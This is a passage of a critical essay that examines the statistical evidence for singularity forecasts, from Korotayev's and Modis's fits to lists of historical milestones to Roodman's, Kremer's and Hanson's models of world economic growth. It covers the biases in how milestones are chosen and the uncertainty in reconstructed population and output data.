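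Korotayev draws the opposite conclusion from much the same data. In his view, a singularity date indicates an inflection point, after which change slows. His main evidence is world population. It was following a curve that would have reached infinity in 2027 but, by his reckoning, began to leave that curve in the early 1970s. He finds a similar turn in world output at about the same time, and cites studies that suggest technological progress has slowed too.

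LePoire also expects an inflection, partly because resources are limited and partly because rapid change makes skills obsolete, encourages short-term investment and brings products into use before anyone has tested them properly. He thinks progress would continue after the inflection, but slowly enough for society to adapt.

The inflection reading was right about population, but it makes the fitted date much less informative. A hyperbola has no inflection point, so fitting one can't show when the inflection happens. If growth turned in 1973, then 2027 is at most a deadline by which growth must have left the curve. The population precedent is also weaker for technology. A smaller population may produce fewer inventors, but people who want smaller families don't necessarily want fewer inventions.

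Roodman sees the infinity as a sign of instability and explains why with a simple model. Output depends on technology, labour, capital and skills. All four inputs and yearly output start at 1. If each input doubles over a generation, output quadruples, because there is twice as much labour, capital and skill, and better technology gets twice as much out of them. Society can then invest four times as much as before, so in the next generation each input rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36.

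Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much society spends on research. When Roodman dropped that assumption, his model economies either exploded or decayed. When he also added natural resources that production uses up, the economy exploded and then collapsed. This instability is a good reason to doubt that growth will stay at its present rate for centuries. But it is compatible with a boom, a collapse, or one followed by the other, so it rules out little as a forecast.

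### How high is the ceiling?

Modis thinks the singularity cannot happen because natural growth always follows an S-curve, which at first resembles an exponential. He estimates how much growth remains from the point at which the two curves become distinguishable. When a quantity has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher, a difference Modis considers too large to miss. The ceiling is then between seven and eight times the current level.

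Modis then applies this to Kurzweil's "knee", the moment when exponential growth starts to transform society. He places the knee at 7% of the ceiling for US oil production, 8% for world population and about 12.5% for transistors on a chip. The ceiling would then be 8 to 14 times as high as the knee, so only about a tenfold rise would remain. He thinks that is too little for a singularity by the middle of this century.

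Some forecasts based on S-curves have been accurate. Using data up to 1988, when many people feared a catastrophe, Modis predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the United States. By 1995, it had leveled off at about that share. He believes society often restrains dangerous trends like this without anyone planning it.

But we can know that a limit exists without knowing how high it is. Two years before Modis's chapter appeared, Chalmers also accepted that physics limits the speed and intelligence of machines, but he saw little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

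The mathematics also doesn't set the upper limit on growth that Modis needs. If growth still looks exponential, it has probably covered less than 13% of the way to its ceiling, which means only that the ceiling is at least seven times the current level. To get an upper limit, Modis adds the premise that a process can't have a serious impact on society before it has reached about 10% of its ceiling. He compares a process at that early stage to a seedling that a rabbit can still eat. His three cases support this premise only modestly, because he chose the position of each knee by judgement and, for chips, also assumed when growth would end.

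One of Modis's own estimates contradicts the premise. His S-curve for world population stays below 10 billion until at least 2100 when fitted to the 20th century. When he fits it to the past 2,000 years, the ceiling is 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. If that ceiling were correct, the population of 6 billion in 2000 would have been at about 0.3% of it, and people had certainly had a serious impact by then. (Modis also writes that this curve was 23% complete, which would mean a ceiling of only about 26 billion.) In either case, the ceiling depends heavily on which years he included.

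Internet use shows that the apparent limit of a trend can rise. Modis wrote that it had already reached its limit in the United States, at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans now use the internet. He did expect new growth phases to follow old ones, and he argued that a series of small S-curves forms a larger one that must also level off. That may be true, but the height at which the larger curve levels off would still be unknown.

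The height of the ceiling matters because exponential growth can approach even a very high one quickly. While growth is still nearly exponential, doubling the ceiling delays the inflection point by only one doubling time. A ceiling 1,000 times higher delays it by about ten doubling times, or 20 years for a quantity that doubles every two years. Kurzweil can therefore agree that growth will end in an S-curve, and according to Modis he does, but he expects this to happen only after the singularity. He and Modis disagree about whether the ceiling is above the level at which society would be transformed.

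### From a trend to a forecast

A trend needs a mechanism that explains the growth before it can become a forecast. Roodman describes a forecast that lacked one, made at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation took the shape of the outbreaks in Wuhan and Italy, fitted the early part to American data and extended the curve. Critics called this mere curve-fitting because the model did not represent how the virus spread from person to person. A mechanism lets forecasters work out what happens when behaviour changes. Roodman's equation for world output has a mechanism, since it is a special case of models that economists already use.

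The 1960 population equation also had a mechanism but still failed, so forecasters need evidence that the mechanism's conditions persist as well. Popper recommended trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear. He thought historicists were unable to do this, and called this inability a "poverty of imagination". Forecasters who identify such conditions can measure them directly.

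Finally, a forecast needs a stated range that accounts for doubt about the choice of curve. Roodman's model puts the explosion of world output at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, but he points out that this range assumes the model's structure is correct. Modis's 75% likewise applies only if population follows a logistic curve. The choice of curve can change a forecast greatly. Modis's two curves fit the past almost equally well, but their dates for the next milestone on his list differ by 24 years.

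## Do lists of historical milestones show real acceleration?

Both of Modis's curves describe a list of turning points that get closer together over time. In his list, about 3 billion years separate the first life on Earth from the first many-celled organisms, 6,000 years separate farming from writing, and 45 years separate the transistor from the internet. Kurzweil uses such lists as evidence that change has been speeding up since life began. But a list made by looking back from the present can have shrinking intervals even if events happened at a steady rate.

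### Where the lists come from

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the choice could be biased, so he gathered thirteen lists. They included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and Encyclopaedia Britannica, a list by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and one of his own. He added his own partly because all the other authors except Sagan had neglected the 20th century.

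Modis sorted the 302 dates in the lists into time bins, each wider than the one after it by a constant factor. He chose the widths so that each bin contained one cluster of dates, and used the peak of each cluster as the date of one of his 28 "canonical" milestones.

To compare milestones, Modis defined the importance of each as the complexity it added to the world multiplied by the time until the next one, and he assumed that all the milestones were equally important. The complexity each one added is then a constant divided by the time until the next. Modis therefore calculated his complexity curve from these gaps alone, without measuring complexity separately.

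Kurzweil plotted these milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, had compiled a separate list of 20 "phase transitions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

Korotayev turned the gaps in both lists into rates, so that a gap of 50 years became 0.02 milestones a year. He then fitted the equation

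rate = C/x^β

where x is the number of years left before the singularity, and C and β are constants. He chose the singularity date that gave the best fit.

| | Modis's list, as used by Kurzweil | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 27 | 20 |
| First event | Origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago | Origin of life, 4 billion years ago |
| Last event | Internet and human genome, 1995 | Collapse of the communist bloc, 1991 |
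| C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Exponent β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |
| Date of the singularity | 2029 | 2027 |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. Both curves are almost exactly simple hyperbolas. A C of about 2 means the next milestone arrives after about half the time remaining before the curve's singularity.

Modis calls the same pattern exponential because he measures growth per milestone instead of per year. In his exponential fit, each milestone adds 2.1 times as much complexity as the last. The gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor, so this curve has an end date too.

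Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts when he first came across lists of historical milestones, and he still has many complaints about how their compilers chose and dated events. He changed his mind because two lists from different sources followed nearly the same equation.

### A steady history that seems to accelerate

Suppose that one important event has happened every year for the past 1,024 years, so there has been no acceleration at all. A chronicler has no room for all of them and picks the events of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years ago, and so on, doubling the age each time. These are some of the entries:

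| Years ago | Years until the next event on the list | Listed events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 512 | 0.002 |
| 256 | 128 | 0.008 |
| 64 | 32 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each gap is half the event's age, x, so the rate is exactly 2/x. The points form a straight line on logarithmic axes, with an exponent of 1 and an R² of 1. This equation is almost the same as Korotayev's for Modis's list, yet it comes entirely from how the chronicler chooses events. The singularity falls on the day the chronicler makes the list, so someone who used the same rule in 1500 would have put it in 1500.

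The rule spreads events evenly over the logarithm of their age, and any list with roughly this spacing gives a similar line. Modis's method favoured such spacing because he took one milestone from each bin and the bins widened by a constant factor. He says he chose these bins because of how the dates clustered. But the people who compiled his source lists may have picked events much as the chronicler did.

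The journalist Kevin Drum (2005), in the Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, noticed that one of the charts in Kurzweil's book stopped about 30 years before the book came out. When Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote, it implied major inventions about a week apart. Kevin Kelly argued more generally in his online book *The Technium* that on any graph of this kind, the singularity appears to be about now, no matter when someone draws the graph.

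Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a logarithmic axis of years before the present can't continue into the future. He said the charts show only that acceleration has occurred. He is right about the axis, but this means the milestone charts don't support any particular date for the singularity. The chronicler's list also shows that a straight line on such a chart doesn't establish past acceleration.

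Korotayev's dates fall a few decades after the lists end because he measures time back from a fitted date instead of from the present. If each gap is half as long as the one before, the time from a milestone to the singularity equals the gap just before that milestone. In Modis's list, the gap from 1461 to 1775 therefore gives a singularity in 2089, the gap from 1775 to 1900 gives 2025, the gap from 1900 to 1950 gives 2000, and the gap from 1950 to 1995 gives 2040.

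A fitted date of 2029 is a compromise between the dates implied by a few recent gaps like these. The billions of years before them hardly affect it, because moving the singularity by 20 years makes no visible difference to the position of an event a million years ago. Panov's own calculation gave 2004, while Korotayev's gave 2027 from the same list.

### Why recent events crowd the lists

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber makes a list of historical milestones and then explains why readers should distrust it. He starts about 40,000 years before 2040 and halves the time left until 2040 at each step. He finds a major development near every date, including farming, writing, printing and the industrial revolution, and allows an error of about 10%.

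He then admits that he may have noticed patterns that fit and ignored others, because he was born in 1963, should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040, and would very much like to see the singularity. He adds that a historian in 1525 could have found a similar pattern. Printing reached Europe in about 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps had kept halving, history would have converged around 1540.

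Schmidhuber suggests that the pattern may come from how people and societies allocate memory. Perhaps they follow the chronicler's rule, giving about the same space to events from two to four lifetimes ago as to those from four to eight lifetimes ago, and so on, doubling the interval each time. He doesn't test this, but old history books could provide a test. If he is right, the milestones in lists written in 1800 should get closer together as they approach 1800. On a real hyperbola ending in 2029, milestones around 1800 would still have been about a century apart.

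Authors can also create acceleration by dividing recent history more finely than earlier history. Modis's latest list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), counts the Renaissance, the printing press and the scientific method as one milestone, although they took well over a century. The last four milestones on the list are modern physics; nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, grouped together; the internet; and AI. All four fall within 120 years, and a historian in the year 3000 might well treat them as one milestone.

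Something similar happens with evolution. Eight consecutive milestones in the list Korotayev fitted, from the first primates to the differentiation of human DNA types, mostly follow our ancestry. Biologists distinguish the branches closest to us in more detail, so these milestones get closer together towards the present. The biologist PZ Myers has pointed out that one could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows.

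The format of a list can affect whether it shows acceleration. Sagan's calendar compresses the history of the universe into a single year, so each second represents about 475 years. His entries for the past 4,800 years are all 400 to 500 years apart, or about one per second, and show no acceleration. Modis noticed that the calendar seemed to have driven Sagan's choice of events. If a format can hide acceleration in this way, a different format can also create the appearance of acceleration.

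Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, gives two arguments against the idea that the crowding of milestones is only a matter of perception. The first is that when someone picks only a handful of milestones from 700,000 years, their importance should survive the passage of time. The second is that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for anyone to have forgotten a major one.

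The first reply is convincing for fire and language, but less so for the internet and AI, which are too recent to judge in hindsight. The second addresses the worry about forgetting, but not the worry that recent history is divided more finely. It also means that most of the long record adds little to his forecasts.

There are still good reasons to think that technology has sped up. Early humans made the same basic type of stone hand axe for more than a million years, while hardly any modern tool has stayed in use unchanged for even a century. World population also grew faster and faster until the 1960s, which we can measure without choosing a list of events. The lists are consistent with this acceleration, but they are poor evidence that it follows a hyperbola or that a singularity will happen on a particular date.

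### How much does an R² of 0.999 prove?

In Korotayev's fit, each milestone's date determines its horizontal position, and the gap to the next milestone determines its height. These aren't independent, because the next milestone must come before the singularity, so the gap can't be longer than the time left. An event a billion years ago can have a gap of hundreds of millions of years, but an event a century before the singularity can have a gap of at most a century. This limit alone makes the points slope in the direction expected from acceleration.

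The rest of the close fit comes from the enormous range of dates. In Modis's list, the gaps between milestones vary from about a third to three-quarters of the time left before 2029. That variation is large for forecasting the next milestone, but it almost disappears on a graph that runs from 10 billion years to less than 100. Even if the gaps were random, anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths of the time left, a list this long would typically give an R² of about 0.995.

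In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) objected to Kurzweil's use of R² for a different reason. Two straight lines, one steep and one nearly flat, are perfectly correlated, although one would be a terrible description of the other. This is a fair warning about correlation in general, but it applies less to Korotayev, who fitted the slope and height of his line to the data. The bigger problem with Korotayev's R² is that almost any list with this range of dates would produce a high value.

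In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) also compares the hyperbola with an exponential curve in calendar time. The exponential's R² for the same points is only 0.28, which rules it out as a description of the list. But an exponential would also fit the chronicler's list badly, so the comparison can't show whether the acceleration happened in history or came from the choice of events.

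### How independent are the lists?

Korotayev's main defence is that Modis and Panov worked separately and had no source in common. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were Russian works and 9 were Russian translations of Western ones. Their milestones often differ too. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten and Panov seven, and few match closely. Korotayev finds it striking that such different lists lead to nearly the same equation.

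This rules out one author copying the other, but not a shared habit of choosing events. Two authors could pick completely different events and still get the same curve if both spaced them evenly on a logarithmic scale of age. The less the lists agree about what happened, the harder it is to see the curve as a record of particular events. The similar dates are also less surprising than they look, because both authors compiled their lists in the early 2000s and put their last two milestones in 1950 and the 1990s.

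Modis's 2002 paper also includes Richard Coren's list of 13 "critical transitions", which goes from printing, in about 1445, to digital electronics, in about 1945, with no industrial revolution in between. Coren dated both by counting back from 2140. On average, each of his transitions is about 4.5 times closer to that year than the one before. If the gaps between transitions kept shrinking at the same rate after the last one, which was 500 years, the singularity would come around 2085, more than half a century after Korotayev's dates. Modis fitted an S-curve to Coren's list and found a midpoint around 1860, compared with 1990 for his own list. He called this exceptionally good agreement, but said it must be partly luck.

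The lists behind Modis's averages weren't fully independent either. By 2006 he was counting 14 lists and wrote that two of them, Boyer's and his own, were heavily biased by the other 12. Boyer had supplied no dates, so Modis added them himself. Another source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil then counted Modis's average as another list and claimed support from 15 independent sources.

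Later studies often start from the same material. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reuses Panov's 20 events. For his 2025 study, Modis combined three of his old lists with 25 ChatGPT-generated milestones that he checked and edited. Because ChatGPT was trained on existing writing, its milestones probably reflect the biases of earlier authors.

Korotayev's comparison with population is stronger, because population data come from a different kind of source. The 1960 population curve has nearly the same exponent and end date as his milestone curves. If more people produce more inventions, milestones should become more frequent as the population grows. This could explain acceleration in human history, but not in the billions of years before humans.

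In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) finds that cosmic evolution slowed down for a few billion years after the Big Bang. Whether a list shows one continuous acceleration therefore depends partly on where it begins.

### Who decides what counts as a milestone?

A forecast tests a trend better than a fit does, because the author can't choose the events in advance. Modis's exponential trend implied gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years after 1995, which put the next three milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. Twenty years after his first paper, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* that none of them had appeared. He took this to confirm that there was no need for a singularity, and expected the next milestone around 2033, as his S-curve predicted.

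If Modis's judgement is right, the exponential trend has failed, but others could judge differently. Korotayev's hyperbola, if extended beyond 1995, gives milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, although he doesn't expect it to continue. A supporter of the curve could point to CRISPR gene editing and the deep learning breakthrough in 2012, the first mRNA vaccines in 2020, and the spread of AI chatbots from late 2022. Modis would presumably reject most of these as less important than the transistor, and neither side has a rule that could settle the disagreement.

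People disagree about which milestones belong on these lists. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) asked why one of Kurzweil's charts included personal computers but not spaceflight, and printing but not art. Someone told Modis that he should have included Facebook on his list because it was as important as the internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was.

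Modis has since accepted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, 28 years after the internet. His exponential forecast had put the gap at 13 years and his S-curve forecast at 38, so the S-curve was closer but still wrong by ten years. But Modis made both forecasts and also chose the milestone used to test them, deciding that AI counted and that nothing between 1995 and 2023 did.

He has tried to make the choice of events less personal. For the 2025 study he emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, and he counted an event as major only if it appeared at least twice in his data. But the few scientists he credits with new suggestions had seen his list first, and each proposed only one or two additions. In a fairer test, historians would receive a written definition of a milestone, then choose and date events without seeing any list or curve.

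Even then, they would have to wait to judge the latest milestone, because Modis defines the complexity a milestone adds by how long the next one takes to arrive. For AI, he expects the next milestone around 2050.

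## Has the world economy followed one accelerating curve?

World output seems a better test of acceleration than a list of milestones, because economists can add it up without deciding which events mattered. Roodman's forecast of infinite output around 2047 is based on a series of world output. Most of that series is a reconstruction, because nobody kept accounts of output for most of history. Whether the economy has been accelerating for 12,000 years or only for the past 500 depends largely on these reconstructed figures.

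### Where the numbers come from

Researchers estimate GWP in the distant past by multiplying population by average income, both of which they have to reconstruct. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023) describes three ways to estimate population. Geneticists can work out roughly when a population grew, and archaeologists can count bones, tools and pots, but neither method gives a reliable world total over thousands of years. The third is educated guesswork, in which researchers collect figures region by region, adjust them and fill the gaps.

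The most influential figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky. Their estimate for the period before 10,000 BC depends partly on how densely gorillas live today. Many later authors reused the atlas. Newberry found that HYDE, a database often used for this purpose, is nearly identical to it, apart from better figures for recent decades and some local additions. McEvedy and Jones had relied on estimates from decades earlier.

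Published population series rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, according to Roodman. HYDE's own margins of error are much larger for early dates, at 100% for 10,000 BC and 75% for AD 1, though they fall to 25% for 1700 and 1% for 2000. The series agree so well mainly because researchers copied one another's estimates.

Income is even harder to estimate. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it for AD 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and at shorter intervals after that. The economist Brad De Long went back to a million years BC by inferring ancient income from ancient population growth. He relied on a pattern that held from the early 19th century until about the Second World War, when average income was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth. Roodman doubts that this relationship held when nearly everyone lived close to subsistence.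 De Long's method also gives a rise in income from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated a fall from $467 to $453.

For his own series, Roodman assumes an income of $400 a year in 10,000 BC, uses Maddison's figures for AD 1 and 1000, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. Counting only every tenth year after 1950, the series has 36 values for GWP since 10,000 BC. Of these, 21 are for dates before 1500, and only two of those use an income estimate made for that date. The rule for filling gaps can also get the direction of change wrong. Historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer workers shared the land, but in this series average world income falls between 1300 and 1400. Before 1500, the GWP series contains little information beyond population, and its population figures for those years come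 from the 1978 atlas.

The average doubling times below follow from Roodman's GWP figures.

| Period | Average doubling time of GWP |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | About 15,000 years |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 950 years |
| AD 1–1500 | 830 years |
| 1500–1820 | 220 years |
| 1820–1913 | 49 years |
| 1913–1950 | 39 years |
| 1950–1970 | 15 years |
| 1970–2019 | 20 years |

Growth sped up over the period as a whole, but unevenly. Between 5000 BC and AD 1500, output grew more than 130-fold while the doubling time hardly changed. If growth had followed a smooth curve with Roodman's B of 0.55, it would have been more than four times as fast between AD 1 and 1500 as in the 5,000 years before. In the series, it was only about 14% faster. Nearly all the acceleration happened around the beginning of farming and after 1500.

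### Kremer's feedback loop

The best-known explanation for a single curve is that more people produce more inventions, which then support more people. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this loop in a 1993 paper, and a simple version of his model produces a hyperbola.

Suppose output is

Y = A·P^(2/3)

where A is the level of technology and P is population. The exponent is less than 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is Y/P, or A/P^(1/3). In a society near subsistence, any rise in income lets more children survive, until population growth has brought income back down. A/P^(1/3) therefore stays constant, which means that population is proportional to A³. A 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

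Now suppose everyone has the same small chance of making a useful invention, and each invention improves technology by the same percentage. Doubling the population then doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves. Since population grows three times as fast as technology, its growth rate doubles too, which gives the hyperbolic equation with B = 1.

Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. He also reported that among regions isolated from one another, those that started with larger populations later had faster technological change. That evidence doesn't depend on the shape of the world population series, but it comes from only a handful of regions.

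The loop accelerates only if new ideas don't become too hard to find. If each 1% improvement in technology lowers the rate of further improvement by β%, then B in the simple model above is 1 − β/3, and growth stops accelerating when β reaches 3. Roodman cites a 2020 study of the modern United States that put β at 3.1, which would be high enough to remove the acceleration. However, a figure for modern American research may not apply well to ancient farming.

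In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel also found that the method of estimation matters. He reports that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth with newer data for a key parameter. He adds, from a brief reading of agricultural history, that the model probably overstates the role of innovation before modern times, because farmers could also produce more by clearing land, keeping more draught animals or adopting crops from elsewhere.

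### Adding chance to the curve

A smooth equation leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Most earlier researchers drew a curve and treated the distance between it and the data as error. Roodman wanted shocks to affect what happened next, so that a plague would shrink the economy and a smaller economy would then grow more slowly. He adapted mathematics that economists use to price stock options. Informally, his model is

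growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where y is GWP and δ is a constant gain or loss, such as the gradual loss of knowledge.

Roodman shows 20 alternative histories generated by the model, all starting with the same output in 10,000 BC. In one, output becomes infinite by 3000 BC, while in others it is still finite in AD 5000. The real series looks typical of the group.

The model gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, when fitted to the data since 10,000 BC. Half of the model's paths from actual output in 2019 reach infinity by 2047, and the chance that a path never does is about 1 in 10^69.

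Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. It didn't, and the reason is easiest to see in y^(−B), which falls to zero as output goes to infinity. Without shocks, it would decline steadily from 2019 and reach zero in about 28 years. Shocks speed up or slow down this decline, but in Roodman's model their effect weakens as y^(−B) approaches zero, while the downward push stays almost the same. With his fitted values, shocks typically move the date it reaches zero by only about six years. Only extreme and sustained bad luck could prevent infinite output altogether.

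The near-certainty therefore comes from the equation as much as from history. Roodman gave the shocks this mathematical form because it made the model solvable, and he warns that the model may misjudge how random history has been. The figure of 1 in 10^69 also does not account for a possible change in B. The fall in birth rates was such a change, and it ended hyperbolic population growth.

Roodman also refitted the model to other versions of the data:

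| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred version, from 10,000 BC, with every tenth year after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BC, with every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Preferred version, lowered in line with HYDE's margins of error | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred version, raised in line with HYDE's margins of error | 0.62 | 2043 |
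| World population in place of GWP | 0.56 | 2175 |

Roodman found that raising or lowering all the early figures together had little effect. This offers only limited reassurance, because the dispute is about whether some figures are wrong relative to others. An error in the figure for AD 1 alone would change the growth rates before and after it in opposite directions.

Other choices affect the projected date more. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used De Long's figures and found a similar scale effect, of 0.5 to 0.75. Extrapolating from growth between AD 500 and 1000 then puts infinite output around 2100, but extrapolating from growth between 1300 and 1950 puts it in the late 20th century. Nielsen's *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2016) fitted a hyperbola with B = 1 to Maddison's data for AD 1000–1955, and the curve reaches infinity in 1972. Roodman's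 date is still in the future partly because his B is lower.

### The industrial revolution and the slow decades since

To test whether the industrial revolution belonged to the longer trend, Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He then added the 1820 figure and repeated the test for 1870, and did the same for 1913. Both times, actual output was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, even though the model included the earlier industrial growth.

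Since 1990 the errors have gone the other way, with four low results in a row. If the equation were right, high and low results would come in random order. Roodman concludes that the growth of the 19th century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. His formula gives growth of about 7% a year for an economy the size of the world's in 2019, but actual growth was about 3%.

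Nielsen reaches the opposite conclusion about the industrial revolution. He plots one divided by GWP, finds nearly a straight line from AD 1000 to 1955, and argues that industrialisation had no effect on the path of growth. But Maddison's data include only four points between 1000 and 1700, and the figure for AD 1 is 77% away from the curve. Roodman's test of what someone in 1700 could have predicted is stronger, because in a fit to the whole period, data from the industrial revolution help determine the curve.

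### Can the ancient data support any curve?

Garfinkel reviewed the claim that, from the start of farming until the 20th century, the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size, and found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000–400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

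The early data can settle little about whether growth accelerated, because the answer depends on an uncertain estimate of the population in AD 1. In Roodman's series, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,080 years between AD 1 and 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if 250 million people were alive in AD 1, instead of 168 million, the doubling times become about 1,680 and 1,850 years, so growth slowed slightly. An error of this size is well within HYDE's margin of 75%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised the same problem in a reply to the review, although he disagreed with much of the rest.

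Roodman objected that the review mostly tested B = 1, whereas any B above zero implies a singularity. His own estimate was 0.55, so evidence against B = 1 wasn't evidence against his estimate. He also complained that the review never specified a statistical model, which made it unclear what result would count against the hypothesis.

Garfinkel accepted both criticisms, but he had also run a test that let B take any value. Using population data up to 1700, he got a range for B from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, so he couldn't rule out exponential growth. But the range also reaches almost as high as Roodman's estimate, so the test isn't strong evidence against a slowly accelerating curve. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most end dates, but that result depended mainly on one interval, 10,000–5000 BC, when farming began.

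He also explained why a positive B in the full data proves less than it seems to. In a world with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards, the growth rate changes only once. But the economy is larger during the 2% period, so a regression would show growth rising with size and give a B well above zero. Extending the fitted curve would then predict an infinite economy, though nothing in this world would cause one. Any data series that includes the industrial revolution could mislead in the same way.

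Archaeologists also use radiocarbon dates to estimate past populations. They assume that more people leave more charcoal, bones and other remains, so the number of dated finds from each century should roughly track population. Garfinkel found that many recent regional studies show a large burst of growth, which researchers often link to the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat or falling population. In Europe, farming brought booms and busts instead of steady growth. This pattern fits distinct phases better than a smooth curve.

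The method can also mislead, because old remains decay, and people who settle down or start making pots leave more behind even if their numbers stay the same. Christiano doesn't trust it to track growth through such changes. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one-in-three chance that these data provide almost no evidence about the dispute.

Christiano mainly argues that a model with three separate phases has more numbers to adjust than a single curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thinks the three-phase model fits the most reliable data, those since 1500, very badly, because growth rose over several centuries instead of jumping. He points out that if the figures for AD 1–1500 are worthless, nobody can use the slow growth in that period as evidence against the smooth curve either.

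Garfinkel replied that a transition could easily take several centuries as new methods spread unevenly around the world. An unusual event, the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes in Europe, Asia and Africa, may also have caused part of the growth after 1500. He is drawn to the idea of distinct growth phases because foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to grow in such different ways. Farmers can accumulate animals and tools that foragers can't carry, and industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research.

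The data don't settle this disagreement. Growth accelerated for about 450 years after 1500, which both accounts can explain. Garfinkel argues convincingly that the earlier evidence is too weak to establish a long trend, but his case for separate phases relies on much of the same evidence. He says he finds the two accounts about equally plausible.

### Growth in steps

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the idea of phases mathematically in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He treats the world economy as a combination of sectors that each grow exponentially. The fastest-growing sector is at first too small to affect the total, but it eventually becomes the largest, and the whole economy then grows at its rate.

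His simplest version adds four exponentials. It misses the data by 1.8% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. The comparison isn't quite fair, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three.

One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried another formula, which combines an old sector x and a new sector y as

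(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the sectors simply add up. A larger a makes the switch to the new sector more abrupt, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. With this formula, three modes were enough:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

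The change to farming was abrupt (a = 2.4), which Hanson explains by competition between farmers and hunters for the same land. The change to industry was slow (a = 0.09) because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

Each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. (For hunting, the comparison is with the growth of animal brains.) If another mode follows the same pattern, the economy will double every one to two weeks. The timing of such a change is much less clear. The preferred model gives an estimated date of 1976 or 1996, both before the 2000 revision. The four-exponential version gives dates from 1963 to 2162.

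This forecast is very speculative because it is based on only two or three earlier transitions. Recent growth has also been slower than Hanson's preferred model predicts, as it has for Roodman's. If industry became the larger part of the economy in 2020, the economy should then have been growing at about 5.5% a year, on its way to 11%, but actual growth before the pandemic was about 3%.

Hanson's growth modes don't rule out a singularity either. If growth in each mode is more than 100 times as fast as in the one before, and no mode continues for many more doublings than its predecessor, the time between new modes keeps shrinking. Roodman points out that with an endless series of such modes, output would reach infinity at a finite date, even though growth within each mode is exponential. Hanson considers an infinite series unreasonable and asks only whether there will be one more mode.

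### When does the equation apply?

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at the funder Open Philanthropy, concluded that the equation holds only if extra output leads to extra people. In his account, the demographic transition broke this link around 1880.

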